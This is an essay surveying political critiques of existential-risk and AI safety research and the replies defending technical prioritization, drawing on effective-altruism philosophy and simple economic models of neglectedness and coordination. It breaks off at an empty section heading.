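# Defenses of technical prioritization against political critiques of existential-risk research

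## What the critics charge and what the defenders answer

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. A collapse from which civilization never recovered would qualify, even if there were survivors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002 and refined it in 2013, in a definition that Hobson and Corry (2023) quote in *Existential security*. Existential-risk researchers study these risks and ways to prevent them, usually focusing on nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence.

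The field is small and has grown fast, with help from wealthy individuals and foundations. Much of that growth has come through effective altruism (EA), the project of finding the best ways to help others and acting on them, and the movement built around it. E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* credits effective altruists and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, with popularizing the concept of existential risk. Effective altruists ask how much good one more hour or dollar would do, and existential risks rank high by that measure because they threaten everyone who might ever live and few people work on them. Still, many people who study existential risk are not effective altruists, and some of the sharpest critics discussed below work in the field.

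In this debate, technical work means research on the safety of the technology itself. In AI, much of this research is called alignment, which Paul Christiano (2022), in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, defines as the problem of building systems that try to do what their designer wants. For example, a researcher might test a model for deception by giving it a task it cannot complete honestly, then checking its report against the log of what it did. Political work means trying to change who holds power over the technology and under what rules, such as by campaigning for a law on frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Supporters of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, had to win over the legislature and then the governor, who vetoed it. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*,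 describes another campaign, ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan against extinction risk from superintelligence, and says that most policymakers have never heard of the danger.

Technical prioritization is the view that research on the safety of the technology itself should have priority over work on who holds power over it. The two kinds of work are not sharply separated. For example, a deception test becomes a political instrument once a law requires systems to pass it before release. But most people in the debate can tell which kind of work they mainly do.

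### Five objections

Critics who make the root-cause objection say the field treats symptoms and leaves alone the institutions that produce the danger. Philosophers who write about effective altruism call this the institutional critique, and Dietz (2018), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, lists Amia Srinivasan's 2015 review "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" as one statement of it. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* applies the charge to AI, arguing that a policy that groups every worry under "safe AI" may produce standards and reporting duties without changing the constant surveillance and declining worker power that make AI profitable.

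The distraction objection is that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from present harms. It became a public dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that other researchers on the social risks of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm the industry was already causing. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and co-authors made the objection more mildly in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press. They would still address the distant dangers, but they think that focusing only on extinction leads to worse governance, since AI will change infrastructure, labor markets and public debate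 long before it threatens human survival.

The depoliticization objection is that calling a problem technical hides choices about values and power. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, raises it against the International AI Safety Report, a survey of risks and remedies by 96 experts. Dobbe draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that manages hazards across a whole system, including its operators and managers. On that view, examining a model alone cannot establish that it is safe. Dobbe also points out that the experts list risks without explaining how they chose them, a kind of choice that technical vocabulary makes easy to miss. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues more broadly that stories of humans against machines obscure the ordinary question of which companies and governments use AI on whom.

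The legitimacy objection is that a small, unrepresentative group sets priorities for all of humanity. Cremer and Kemp (2021) raised it from inside existential-risk research in *Democratising Risk*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) turns it into an objection about jurisdiction, arguing that society keeps relying on an "unrepresentative set of elite technical developers" to answer social questions about their own products. The paper suggests that this habit lasts partly because narrow technical fixes are easy to score with a number, unlike an organization's safety practices.

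The last charge, the dependence objection, is that technical results reduce risk only if political decisions put them to use. The computer scientist Stephen Casper argues this in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*. Casper reasons that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe arises from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI to nuclear technology. Reactors nearly always make electricity when their operators want it, and warheads destroy cities when their owners want that, so the "alignment" of nuclear technology is close to solved, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons. Casper adds that better alignment could do harm by speeding up development and making misuse more effective. This claim goes beyond the dependence objection, and one can accept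 the nuclear comparison without accepting it.

Scholars of international relations and security object that the field thinks too little about the state. Hobson, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Corry, at Leeds, observe that researchers in the field mostly treat risks as plain facts and security as a plain good, and rarely draw on sociology or critical security studies. If "humanity" is to be protected, somebody must protect it, and Hobson and Corry fear that this would be a global security elite, acting within the existing hierarchy of states and presenting its own interests as those of the species. They develop the point through the work of Nathan Sears, whom they credit with bringing an explicit theory of security into the field. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) argued that national-security thinking could make existential threats worse, and that policy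 should aim to secure humankind instead. Hobson and Corry doubt that a way of thinking developed around the sovereign state can be applied to the whole planet without remaining tied to the state.

The charge that existential-risk research neglects politics is too strong for the whole field. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) lists arms races between states and political division over regulating multinational corporations among the factors that raise existential risk. But it treats politics as an obstacle to a good response. Hobson and Corry ask who gets to define the danger and the response, and adding more risk factors does not answer that question.

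### Five replies

Effective altruists answer the root-cause objection by saying that their principles call for political work, such as changing a law or an institution, whenever it would do the most good. Wiblin (2015) called the opposite impression "bizarre on its face" in *Effective altruists love systemic change*, written for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The philosopher Brian Berkey later defended effective altruism against the institutional critique at length.

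The division-of-labor reply is that some people should do the technical research while others do the politics, because a good outcome needs both. A technical alignment researcher made this argument in the comments under Casper's essay, using the example of BSL-4, the strictest containment standard for biological laboratories. The researcher argued that inventing BSL-4 was not a waste of time just because a laboratory in Wuhan studies dangerous viruses under laxer rules. One group should invent such protections and make them cheap, another should campaign for their use, and a third should argue against doing the riskiest experiments at all. Casper did not dispute this and agreed that the protocols are good to have, but answered that leading AI companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness warrants. The two therefore disagree about how much attention alignment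 should get and whether today's alignment methods are already good enough, though the essay had seemed to set technical work against political work.

Defenders also appeal to neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem already receives. With diminishing returns, the fewer resources a problem has, the more an extra unit achieves. Technical safety research, they say, has so few people that the next one would contribute a great deal. They can also use this point against the distraction objection, since a small field cannot have taken much from anybody. Bristow and colleagues note that some on the safety side dispute that resources are imbalanced in their favor.

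Another reply is that the field should stay nonpartisan, which means taking no party's side. Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Being Nonpartisan* says this requires only refusing to identify with a political tribe, not holding moderate opinions or avoiding strong stances. A bipartisan approach, which means working openly with partisans of both parties, is often combined with a nonpartisan one. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, for instance, recommends that safety organizations stay nonpartisan by holding no institutional opinions outside their subject, while building bipartisan support by cultivating champions on the left and the right. Neither approach means staying out of politics. The same essay says that AI safety is politics, since nobody can ask governments to regulate computing power or sign treaties and remain outside it.

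The defenders' remaining reply is that political framings split coalitions. Framing is presenting an issue so that one aspect, such as jobs, extinction or corporate power, stands out. Defenders fear that a frame borrowed from one party's quarrels will please that party's supporters, repel everyone else, and start polarization, in which opinion on an issue divides along party lines. Existential-risk researchers had this worry early. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists among its hazards the possibility that arguments about existential safety become tied to political ideologies, with opinion on climate change as the precedent.

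The table lists each reply with the objections it is meant to answer and the kind of evidence that could support or weaken it.

| Reply | Objections it is aimed at | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| EA principles allow political work | Root cause | Philosophical argument; what effective altruists actually fund and do |
| Division of labor | Dependence, distraction | Formal models; documented decisions that did or did not use technical results |
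| Neglectedness | Distraction, root cause | Counts of researchers and money |
| Nonpartisanship | Depoliticization, legitimacy | Historical comparison; surveys; election records |
| Political framings split coalitions | Depoliticization, root cause | Experiments on messages; surveys |

The defenders answer the legitimacy charge least fully, because none of their five replies focuses on it. The nonpartisanship reply comes closest to addressing it. Christiano, for example, wants alignment to give developers control over how their systems behave, and would then leave the contested choices to developers, customers, regulators and legislators. On this view, alignment researchers should not settle those choices for everyone else.

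### Allocating effort and presenting oneself

Defenders often conflate two claims that need separate support. One is that technical work deserves more resources. The other is that the field should present itself as technical to the public and to politicians. The slogan "AI safety is a technical problem" can mean either, and a person may hold one without the other.

*Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post written for the EA community, shows how much the presentation of a cause can differ from the work done for it. The post advises framing the issue as a technical problem as far as possible and staying on neutral terms with the field of AI ethics, which many people associate with the left. But much of what it proposes is political work in the sense used here: annual bipartisan briefings for politicians, a law requiring companies to report safety incidents, and advisory panels with members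 from both parties. Lobbyists could carry out the whole program and still describe the cause in technical language. Christiano nearly reverses the combination, doing technical research professionally while openly intending to campaign against the deployment of systems that carry a significant risk of killing everyone, and to help states intervene if necessary. Christiano does want to keep alignment separate from the narrower matter of how inoffensive a company makes its chatbot, for fear that people annoyed by the chatbot will turn against alignment too. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, accepted that fear as reasonable but rejected the broader idea that existential safety work is separate from work on present systems.

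The allocation claim rests on estimates of how many people and how much money each kind of work already has, how quickly returns diminish, and how much the next researcher or campaigner would add. A headcount alone is not enough, since a problem may have few researchers because nobody knows how to make progress on it. The dependence objection also applies to this claim. If technical results are worth little until a government or a company acts on them, the value of the next technical researcher depends on how much political work other people are doing, so a small number of technical researchers does not establish that the next person should join them.

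Evidence for or against the presentation claim would show whether a message about corporate power loses listeners that a message about technical failure keeps, whether opinion on AI already divides by party, and whether past causes that avoided partisan language held together longer. Much also depends on which coalition the speaker hopes to keep. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), NPR's guide to the debate, describes a range of competing voices rather than the two camps of older accounts, and a message that reassures one of them may put off another.

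Evidence about how audiences respond to a message cannot replace evidence about where more researchers are needed, or the reverse. An experiment in which voters prefer the technical message gives a funder no reason to pay for another alignment researcher. Nor does a shortage of such researchers give a campaigner reason to avoid the word "power" in front of a legislature. Evidence about audiences also cannot settle the depoliticization objection. Dobbe objects that technical language conceals choices, and a technical message could win broad support because it conceals them. Surveys can measure that support, but whether the message is candid depends on its content, so a critic can press the objection however well the message polls.

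## The reply that effective altruism permits political work

In 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, reviewed *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. MacAskill compares ways of helping by the quality-adjusted life-years they produce, where one quality-adjusted life-year is a year of life in full health. He also asks what one extra donor or doctor adds, and what would have happened without them. Srinivasan objects that a reader can do all of this without asking why some people are so poor. The book does not address debt, imperialism, international finance or the exploitation of labor, which she counts among the deep sources of misery, so she thinks it leaves the world's institutions as they are.

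Srinivasan grants that effective altruists have "no principled reason" to think like benevolent capitalists, and that their commitment to doing the most good might lead them to support an anti-capitalist revolution. But she doubts that they could calculate the expected value of working for one. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into electoral politics. He took the historical odds that a politically ambitious student on the same course becomes a member of Parliament, one in thirty, estimated the resources an average member controls, and arrived at an expected value of £8 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone would do this for a would-be revolutionary, since it would mean assigning a value and a probability to an unrecognizably different society. She argues that the more political the problem is, the less such a model adds to ordinary judgment about what is worth doing.

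The philosopher Alice Crary thinks the problem is more fundamental. Her main example in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) is Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-affiliated group that rates animal charities. Of the nine organizations that received one of its top two ratings for 2019, at least eight focused on farmed animals. Six of those eight worked mainly to improve conditions within industrial farming, while the other two focused more on changing the system. The group explained that it was more confident in its estimates of the short-term effects of welfare reforms than in those of the long-term effects of efforts to change the system.

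Crary sees measurability bias, a tendency to favor whatever is easy to measure, in the ratings, and fears that such reforms may help factory farming last. The ratings are weaker evidence than she suggests, because two of the top-rated groups work on structural change and we can't tell from the list which charities a sounder method would have picked.

Crary, Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen later edited a collection, *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*. Weltman's review of the same title describes the collection as an attack by philosophers and activists on EA's foundations and practical results. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell quotes a related essay in which the three editors argue that EA is "incapable of addressing historically sedimented structural injustices" because its metrics cannot quantify them.

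Crary has since applied the objection to longtermism, and so to much of the case for existential-risk research. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, called longtermism an outgrowth of EA. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, instead traces it to Silicon Valley circles older than EA, but she makes the same complaint about method. She argues that people who reason abstractly about the total welfare of the future will miss many injustices, because seeing them requires knowing the history of the institutions behind them.

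### Wiblin, McMahan and Berkey

Wiblin's *Effective altruists love systemic change* came out in July 2015, two months before Srinivasan's review, so it answers earlier critics. Besides arguing from principle, Wiblin gives examples of political work. Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, was researching and making grants on immigration, criminal justice and macroeconomic policy. Representatives of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, had met British officials to discuss aid. Other effective altruists were lobbying for animal-welfare rules. Wiblin also names three existential-risk organizations, including the Future of Life Institute, that were very interested in how governments regulate new technologies and prevent conflict.

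The list shows that effective altruists do political work, which Srinivasan acknowledges when she mentions their advocacy on factory farming and immigration. But Wiblin gives no budgets or headcounts, so a reader cannot tell whether political projects made up a large part of the movement's work. Some were small, such as a startup that was spending a summer testing whether submissions to US government policy forums had any impact. Wiblin also concedes that effective altruists are seldom revolutionaries, and that groups such as the charity evaluator GiveWell started where the empirical evidence was strongest.

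Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, replies to Srinivasan in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016). He accepts her description of EA as individualistic, writing, "I am neither a community nor a state." He can decide only what he will do, given what other people will in fact do. He could try to reform his state's institutions, but he might then have a much lower chance of making a difference to badly off people. McMahan wants some people to give direct aid and others to work for reform. He compares critics who accept only reform to someone who condemns a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of eliminating its causes.

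Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) restates the opposing view that individuals generally can't change rules and institutions on their own, and that doing so takes collective, political action. McMahan could agree with this view, but each person still has to decide whether to join the collective action, and its chance of success surely matters to that decision.

McMahan's argument fits a single donor better than a large funder. According to Chappell, Open Philanthropy alone gave GiveWell $350 million for its recommended charities in 2022. A funder that large need not treat the rest of the movement's behavior as fixed, because its grants help determine that behavior. McMahan's comparison with the doctor also assumes that treating the wounded does not prolong the war. He finds similar criticisms by some development economists forceful. They argue that foreign aid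 can undermine the work of states, keep popular discontent low enough for dictators to contain, and free the dictators' own money for weapons. Casper similarly suspects that better alignment speeds up AI development.

Brian Berkey gives the most systematic reply in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), which argues that no version of the objection is both plausible and inconsistent with EA's core commitments. If critics mean that institutional reform would do more good than direct aid, the dispute is about evidence, and Berkey allows that effective altruists might turn out to have reason to spend most of their time and money on reform. If critics mean that reform should come first even when it has almost no prospect of success, they must deny that people have less reason to join an effort when it is less likely to succeed, which Berkey finds implausible. Some critics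 answer that successful reform would relieve far more suffering than one person's donations. Berkey agrees, but doubts that this is relevant to what one person should do, since no individual can bring about the reform alone. He adds that global reform takes so long that it would mostly help people other than those who are poor today.

Berkey also notes that existential risk raises a problem for both effective altruists and their critics. Effective altruists who fund work to prevent extinction already accept a low chance of success when the stakes are high enough, so they cannot dismiss institutional reform merely because it is unlikely to succeed. Critics who favor reform despite its low chance of success need a principled reason to rank it above preventing extinction, and Berkey does not see what that reason would be.

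### Chappell's dilemma

Chappell puts this line of reply into a short argument against those who say that EA cannot recognize the need for systemic change:

1. Either the critic's total evidence supports the view that trying to bring about systemic change is a better bet, in expectation, than safer alternatives, or it does not.
2. If it does, EA principles endorse trying to bring about systemic change.
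3. If it does not, the critic has no basis, by the critic's own lights, for thinking systemic change the better option.
4. So in neither case does the critic have a coherent objection to EA principles.

Premise 1 is logically true. It applies even to a critic who thinks the evidence is too weak to support any ranking, because evidence that weak does not support systemic change either.

Premise 2 says that EA principles would endorse what the critic's evidence favors, but whether they would depends on what makes a bet "better". Chappell takes the aim of EA to be promoting other people's well-being. That aim doesn't support a critic who has good evidence that a reform would make a society more just but no evidence that it would make people better off. Chappell offers a compromise in which people first meet their special obligations of justice, provided these are limited, and then practice effective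 altruism. Srinivasan reports that MacAskill sees no reason in principle to exclude values such as justice and self-determination from the calculation. Either change would remove most of the conflict, though not for someone who thinks that justice always comes first.

Premise 3 holds if "the better option" just means the option with better expected results. But people can have reasons to act that do not depend on expected results. Srinivasan holds that you should not make money from exploiting labor even if the good effects would outweigh the bad, because it is your life and it matters what you do with it. Chappell can accommodate this too, since on his account EA need only be one project in a life and leaves room for moral constraints on how one pursues it. He objects more strongly to a critic who is clueless about what a revolution would do, saying it would be indefensible to pass up saving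 someone's life for a gamble that you do not even think is clearly positive in expectation.

That last point is persuasive when the alternative to politics is an insecticide-treated bed net, whose effect on malaria deaths researchers have measured. It is much less persuasive in existential-risk research, where nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research lowers the risk of extinction. A defender of technical prioritization therefore cannot present technical work as the safe option and politics as the gamble. Both are gambles, and Chappell's principles give no reason to prefer either in advance.

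### Obligations that only groups have

McMahan's advice to decide based on what others will do has a known weakness. Dietz uses it in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, drawing on coordination problems described by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan. In a simple case of the same kind, two donors can each either buy bed nets or fund a campaign for a new health law. Each donor's nets do 3 units of good. The campaign does 10 units if both donors fund it and fails otherwise. The table gives the total good done.

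| | Second donor buys nets | Second donor funds campaign |
|---|---|---|
| First donor buys nets | 6 | 3 |
| First donor funds campaign | 3 | 10 |

If each donor expects the other to buy nets, each does the most good they can by buying nets too. Both then follow the principle, but together they do 6 units of good when they could have done 10. Dietz thinks such cases help show that EA covers what each of us ought to do but leaves out what we ought to do together, which he considers an obligation of the group.

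Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that even if Dietz is right, he has not vindicated the other critics. Srinivasan and most other critics seem to think that effective altruists are wrong about what each individual should do, whereas Dietz leaves those individual obligations alone and adds collective ones. Berkey also denies that effective altruism is incomplete in the way Dietz says, because it is a social movement, and people committed to it must be willing to cooperate and pool their resources with others who share the commitment. Theories by Regan and Robert Goodin can explain that requirement without supposing that groups have obligations. Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, adds that effective altruists must decide which commitments are essential partly with the goal of building a movement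 in mind.

Berkey's answer is enough for the two donors, who get 10 if they talk to each other and pool their money. But willingness to cooperate helps only when somebody has noticed the campaign and proposed it. Chappell has "every expectation" that large EA funders would pay for systemic change if they saw compelling evidence for it, and that smaller donors would organize to join in. He therefore treats Antonin Broi's suggestion that the movement is biased against causes with increasing returns as an ordinary factual disagreement. Perhaps it is, but Chappell is predicting how funders would behave, which no principle can guarantee.

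### How effective altruists gather their evidence

Other critics can grant that effective altruists may fund political work and still doubt that they can tell when to do so. According to the epistemic version of the root-cause objection, EA methods leave out the historical and social analysis needed to understand institutions, so people who rely on them misjudge which interventions are best. The economists' worries about foreign aid illustrate this. A trial that counts the deaths bed nets prevent in a district will not usually detect that the government has spent the health money it saved on more soldiers, though someone who knew the country's politics might have expected it.

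Chappell's dilemma does not answer this objection, because it starts from a person's total evidence, and the dispute is over how the person came to have that evidence. Suppose a funder gives a reform campaign a 1 percent chance of achieving 500 units of good. Its expected value is 5, so the funder prefers a bed-net program worth 10. A historian who has studied similar campaigns puts the chance at 4 percent, which makes the campaign worth 20. Under EA principles, the historian should back the campaign and the funder should buy the nets. Neither has reasoned badly from the evidence they have, and the money goes to the nets. If the historian is right, the funder's mistake was in deciding whom to ask before making the estimate.

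Chappell replies to the related charge of measurability bias by arguing that if the bias is recognizably harmful, anyone trying to do the most good has to counteract it. He rejects the idea that only randomized trials count as evidence, and suggests that the record of civil rights activism could justify a high estimate for similar activism today. He also points out that EA funders already support work on existential risk, whose value is very hard to quantify. He asks why the harms of racism should be beyond estimating if these funders can roughly estimate the harm of human extinction.

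This is a good answer to the claim that structural injustice cannot be quantified. Srinivasan's review even includes an extreme example of effective altruists' willingness to estimate, Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>52</sup> possible future people. But rough estimates may still be based on the wrong knowledge. Funders can also correct only for biases they recognize, and the critics argue that people trained in these methods tend not to recognize this one.

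In a footnote, Chappell says he would not know where to begin with someone who thinks that the answers to economic questions come from "eco-feminists" rather than economists. He sets such disagreements aside to look for common ground in ethical theory. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* relies on eco-feminists, among other writers, for the claim that wealth in rich countries depends on treating nature and care work as free resources. Whether a grantmaker ought to read them is the kind of question that the epistemic version raises, and Chappell leaves it out of his argument.

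Crary's version of the critique claims more than the critics need. She holds that values are part of the social world and that only people with the right sensitivities can perceive them. She argues that because effective altruists try to reason from no particular point of view, they lose the capacity to assess social change at all, and adjusting their methods would not restore it. She also thinks it may be confused to judge collective efforts at social change by their causal effects. Yet her complaint about factory farming is largely about effects. She allows that the welfare reforms might hasten the end of the industry, but warns that they might prolong it instead. Choosing between these predictions takes evidence about the reforms' effects.

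A more modest version of the critique, which needs no special theory of value, is that history, fieldwork and a knowledge of institutions improve predictions about political change, and that effective altruists use too little of them. Effective altruists can accept the first claim. Crary reports that Peter Singer and Jeff Sebo have already written that effective altruists should be open to consulting history and social and political theory. The second claim is a criticism of how people do the work, and it could be true of an organization with faultless principles. Wiblin's remark that GiveWell began where the evidence was strongest suggests how this neglect might arise unintentionally.

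The critics also have to support their claims. The historian who gives the campaign a 4 percent chance may be wrong, and a detailed account of how an institution causes harm does not show whether a given campaign will change it. In his *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, Chappell complains that the contributors recount the harms of EA without seriously comparing them with the gains to other people. Neither Crary nor Chappell offers a fair test, which would have social analysts and EA evaluators predict the results of the same proposed campaigns and check those predictions some years later.

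A preference for randomized trials can hardly explain why technical work gets priority in existential-risk research, since no one can run a trial on human extinction. Funders in this field rely on argument and expert opinion, so much depends on which experts they consult. Hobson and Corry's observation that researchers in the field rarely draw on sociology or critical security studies is therefore a more serious criticism than the familiar one about QALYs. It overlaps with the charge that an unrepresentative group sets the priorities, though a very diverse group could still neglect political history.

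### Chappell on political critique

Chappell closes by considering criticism of a movement's effects rather than its principles. In her foreword to the collection, Srinivasan writes that a political critique should look beyond what movements say about themselves to the effects they systematically produce, the structures they reinforce and the people they empower. Chappell accepts that true claims can have bad effects, and says that philosophers have no special expertise in settling disputes about the effects of accepting a moral principle. He then gives two reasons to be wary of the charge.

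His first reason is a presumption in favor of truth and transparency. If the principles of EA are true, he argues, then discouraging people from accepting them for political reasons amounts to lying about morality, and we should demand a great deal of evidence before believing that such a lie is for the best. This would be a fair reply to someone who wanted to suppress the principles, but Srinivasan's passage does not propose that. A critic can openly accept that we should do more good rather than less and still argue that a particular foundation has strengthened an industry it should have opposed.

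The second reason is that political judgments are especially prone to bias, a charge Chappell also applies to the critics. He says that denouncing effective altruism gives "moral cover" to people who would rather not donate. He cites an estimate that every $5,000 given to GiveWell's top charities saves a child's life on average, so dissuading one person from donating $50,000 a year would lead to about ten deaths a year. He concludes that opponents of EA have very likely caused the deaths of a great many children, in the sense that the children would have lived if the opponents had acted otherwise. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion also depends on how many donations the critics have prevented, which Chappell does not estimate. The $5,000 figure is also for charities like the Against Malaria Foundation, so it does not measure the effect of criticizing an AI safety grant.

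Chappell is here arguing about the political effects of a body of writing, on evidence he would presumably find thin if a critic of EA offered it. That is not a reason to reject his main conclusion. He, Berkey and McMahan have shown that a person can accept the principles of effective altruism and work full time on changing laws. But Chappell says that he is defending "some form" of the EA project, and that whether critics describe the existing movement accurately is a sociological question of limited philosophical interest. That question matters a great deal to someone deciding how to fund AI safety. A foundation could follow the same principles and spend its whole budget on alignment research or on campaigning for legislation, depending on how likely it thought each was to succeed. To judge whether it had neglected politics, one would need its grant records, the political proposals it rejected,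 and the names of the people it consulted before rejecting them.

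## Division of labor and neglectedness, the model and the counts

Effective altruists mostly use ideas from economics to compare options such as a grant for alignment research and a grant for a legislative campaign. Comparative advantage helps to decide who should do which job, and diminishing returns help to decide how many people each job should have. Defenders of technical prioritization rely on both ideas. Diminishing returns can also count against them, because the argument favors whichever kind of work has too few people, and the number of people doing each kind has changed in recent years.

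### Comparative advantage

Suppose that in one year Ana can write four useful alignment papers or hold eight useful meetings with legislators, while Ben can write one paper or hold four meetings. Ana is better at both jobs, but writing a paper takes her as long as holding two meetings, while it takes Ben as long as holding four. If each splits the year evenly between the two jobs, together they write 2.5 papers and hold 6 meetings. If Ben only holds meetings, and Ana writes 2.5 papers and spends the rest of her year on meetings, they write the same number of papers and hold 7 meetings.

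This partly supports the division-of-labor reply. A gifted mathematician who is bad at dealing with legislators need not become a lobbyist just because politics matters. But the argument takes the relative value of papers and meetings as given. If a paper is worth more than four meetings, both Ana and Ben should write papers, and if it is worth less than two, both should hold meetings. Critics of technical prioritization dispute that relative value, which can't be determined from Ana's and Ben's talents.

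### The neglectedness formula

Effective altruists try to settle it by combining neglectedness with two other factors: importance, which is how much good it would do to solve the problem, and tractability, which is how easily extra effort makes progress. Multiplied together, the three give the good that an extra dollar does:

> good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

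The three fractions are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness, and their middle terms cancel when multiplied. Neglectedness depends only on the present size of the field. An extra dollar increases the resources of a $1 million field by 0.0001% and those of a $10 million field by 0.00001%.

An exact result requires an assumption about how progress depends on resources. The usual assumption is that value grows with the logarithm of resources, V = k ln R, where R is the amount of resources and k combines importance and tractability. Each doubling of resources then adds the same value, about 0.69k, and one more unit adds about k/R, the derivative of V. If two fields have the same k, the next researcher adds about 0.01k in a field of 100 and about 0.001k in a field of 1,000, a tenth as much.

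A funder with a fixed budget does best by moving money toward the field with the higher k/R until the two ratios are equal. Each field's resources are then proportional to its k. If technical research has twice the k of political work, it should have twice as many people, and under this formula it would still be neglected with only one and a half times as many. So it isn't possible to tell from a headcount which field is neglected without some estimate of k.

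The logarithm is only a convenience. It makes the first researcher in an empty field infinitely valuable, which cannot be right. It also depends on the assumption that people take the best opportunities first. Broi (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, shows how often EA writers rely on this assumption. MacAskill offers it as a rule of thumb in *Doing Good Better*. Owen Cotton-Barratt compares doing good to prospecting for gold, where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground and later ones have to dig. His example is mass vaccination, which was extremely cost-effective until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it.

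### When technical and political work multiply

The formula values each field separately. That is a mistake if one field's results are useless without the other's, as the dependence objection says.

Suppose a good outcome requires both a working safety method and its adoption by the companies or governments in control. Nobody has measured the chance of either, but for illustration, say the chance of a working method is 0.6 and the chance of adoption, given a method, is 0.1. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Raising the chance of adoption by five percentage points makes it 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, a gain of 0.03. Raising the chance of a working method by five points instead makes it 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065, a gain of 0.005. The gain from adoption is six times as large, regardless of how many people work on each problem.

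Progress on one factor is worth only as much as the chance that the other succeeds. A defender of technical work can therefore reverse the example by swapping the numbers. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, and that companies would gladly use a method if they had one, will put the chance of finding a method at 0.1 and the chance of adoption at 0.6. Raising the first by five percentage points is then worth six times as much as raising the second by five. The model supports a critic only if there is evidence that adoption is the less likely of the two.

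In the original example, money is still better spent on the method if raising adoption by five points costs more than six times as much as raising the method's chance by five points. The two chances also may not be independent. The alignment researcher who brought up BSL-4 in the exchange with Casper wanted technical people to make protections cheap as well as invent them, and companies adopt cheap protections more readily. If the research that raises the method's chance to 0.65 also raises the chance of adoption to 0.15, the chance of a good outcome becomes 0.0975, a gain of 0.0375, which is more than the adoption campaign achieved by itself.

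### Campaigns that achieve nothing until they succeed

Marginal returns can also increase. A campaign that falls two legislators short of the number it needs has usually changed no law, so winning over the last two is worth more than winning over all the others. Broi calls an intervention systemic if its marginal returns increase over some large range of spending, and asks whether effective altruists would undertake an excellent systemic intervention if one existed.

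In Broi's illustration, Alice and Bob each have one unit of resources to put toward two interventions. A is a systemic intervention that needs both units, and B is an ordinary one with diminishing returns. The table gives the total good done.

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses A | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice chooses B | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose they always put the next unit where it does the most good. The first unit would do 0.6 in B and nothing in A, so it goes to B. The second would do 0.4 in B and still nothing in A, so it goes to B too. By following their rule at each step, they end up with a total of 1, when putting both units in A would have produced 2.

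The case resembles the coordination problem that Dietz raised against effective altruism, but Broi disagrees with Dietz about the cause. Broi argues that if Alice knows Bob will choose A, she already has an individual reason to choose A and needs no collective obligation, and that real donors can talk to each other first. Broi instead blames the habit of going for the easiest gains, which gives people no reason to save up for a large effort or to ask what they could do together.

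Broi also points out the main difficulty with this argument, which is that nobody knows in advance where the threshold is, so a funder has to work with expected returns. The expected value of the next unit is the value of success times the chance that this unit brings it about. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100 units, each unit adds one percentage point and returns are constant. If low thresholds are more likely, returns diminish, as the standard formula assumes. Returns increase for a campaign that has 10 units when everybody agrees that it needs about 50. Funders who believe a campaign is in that position should either pay for most of what it needs or stay out.

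Chappell sees an ordinary factual disagreement here, not bias, and calls it "just bizarre" to think that effective altruists are inherently opposed to coordinating. Recent grantmaking supports him on coordination, because it includes a large grant and a pooled fund that would be unlikely if donors thought only about the next small unit of resources. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders last updated on November 1, lists a single $160 million grant by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and describes Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors have pooled an expected $45 million for a first round.

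Broi's narrower point still holds, because a large grant to an organization does not show that anyone has asked how big a political campaign would have to be to win. But Broi concedes that nobody has yet shown how much EA researchers rely on the assumption of diminishing returns in practice, and that systemic interventions may be too rare to matter.

Broi adds that early, easy successes may make a larger success harder. When a charity provides a service that the state should provide, the poor people most likely to lobby for it may take their complaints to the charity instead. Voluntary safety practices at AI companies could weaken the demand for a law requiring them in the same way. But they could also show legislators that such a law is workable, so the argument needs evidence from particular cases.

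### How many people do each kind of work

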